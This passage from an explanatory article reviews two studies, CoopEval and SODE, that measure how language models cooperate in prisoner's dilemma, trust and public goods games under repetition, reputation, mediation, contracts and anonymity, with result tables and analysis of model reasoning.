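| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not available |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but poorly in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round even though they would face the same partners again.

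The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all of them voted, and one of the most popular proposals took effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did. In the public goods game, 94% did. In the trust game, most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, because players tended to vote for it and then sign it.

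Mediation worked less well mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate, even when a suitable mediator was available. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

The "after selection" column shows what would happen if users gradually switched to better-scoring models. The simulation starts with equal shares of all six models and repeatedly increases the shares of those that earn more than average. Without a mechanism, selection eliminates the more cooperative models because the others exploit them. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favors models that cooperate reliably with one another, and the average rises to almost 1.

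Encouragingly, this suggests that competition need not destroy cooperation under suitable rules. But the simulation only changes how common each model is. The models don't adapt, and none was built to look for weaknesses in the rules. The figure of 0.99 for repetition also depends on players being unable to leave. Tewolde and colleagues place games in which players can look for another partner between repetition and reputation, but didn't test one. They couldn't calculate a figure for reputation because a model's payoff there depends on the whole changing mix of partners, not just one opponent.

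The averages also don't show which models benefited. Contracts can move payoffs from one player to another, so a model can score above 1 at others' expense. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts before selection, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude's average payoff was about 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. This figure is very uncertain because the researchers ran each combination of models only three times and the results varied widely.

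### Why longer histories did not help

Reputation is the mechanism in *CoopEval* most like public records on an online platform, and it was the least effective. Average cooperation was lower in all four games when models could also see a partner's earlier partners, and their partners, even though this should have helped them tell punishment from cheating.

The difference was small in every game except the trust game, and it wasn't consistent in further tests on the prisoner's dilemma. When the models saw only two past rounds instead of three, the average payoff was 1.54 with fuller histories and 1.49 without them. The safer conclusion is therefore that the extra information didn't help, rather than that it did harm.

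Two other results are hard to reconcile with strategic reasoning about the future. In the prisoner's dilemma, models that saw only their partner's own record earned an average of 1.54 when there was a 70% chance of another round, but 1.32 when the chance was 90%, even though a longer expected future should make a good reputation more valuable. Showing four rounds of history instead of two also lowered cooperation slightly. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models may not handle long histories well.

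The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. This would be worrying on a platform where users can easily change names, since a cheater could get better treatment by taking a new one. However, players lacked a history only in the first round, so the difference may simply be due to cooperation declining over time.

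The models' explanations suggest that uncertainty about what the other players intended was a further difficulty. When partners changed every round, 58% of the explanations mentioned it. They rarely mentioned returning a favor, though they sometimes did when the models had the same partner throughout.

### When models cannot tell who is who

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) hid partners' identities completely. Each group consisted of five copies of the same language model. Every pair played a prisoner's dilemma for exactly ten rounds, with no option to leave early, and then the whole cycle began again. The copies could see the current match so far and unlabelled results from their own earlier matches, so they couldn't tell which of those results involved their current partner.

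The researchers wanted to know whether a few dependable cooperators would improve everyone else's behavior. In some groups, they told two of the five copies to cooperate by default, respond to defections only briefly, and not take advantage of the final rounds. The table shows how much more or less often the other three cooperated than copies did in groups without such instructions:

| Model | Change in cooperation, in percentage points |
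|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.5 |

Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Gemma and Llama answer more directly. Dependable partners made two of the three reasoning models more cooperative and both of the other models less cooperative. Five small models are too few to show that reasoning caused this difference, and much larger models might behave differently.

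The Gemma copies instructed to be dependable cooperators also cooperated about 24 percentage points less often when only two of the five had these instructions than when all five did. Instructing a language model to cooperate therefore does not make it a commitment type.

Jung and colleagues also tested anonymity directly, in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. They told the models either that future opponents would see their choice or that it would stay anonymous. Reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when their choice was public, and the other models about 4 points more often. Both groups responded much more strongly to the partner's reputation. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with partners who had a good record than with those who had a bad one, and the other models 37 points more often.

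The reasoning models had difficulty in longer games partly because they treated each round as if it were the only one. In one match, Qwen estimated that its partner would cooperate half the time. It calculated that defecting would earn 3 on average and cooperating 1.5, so it defected. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it leaves out how the partner might react in later ones.

The researchers then added a sentence reminding models that the best choice for one round might not produce the highest total. In 30-round games against fixed strategies, Qwen had cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous partners than with exploitative ones. With the reminder, the difference grew to 80 points. Qwen also cooperated more in the anonymous groups of five, and its first defections came later. The reminder made little difference to Llama.
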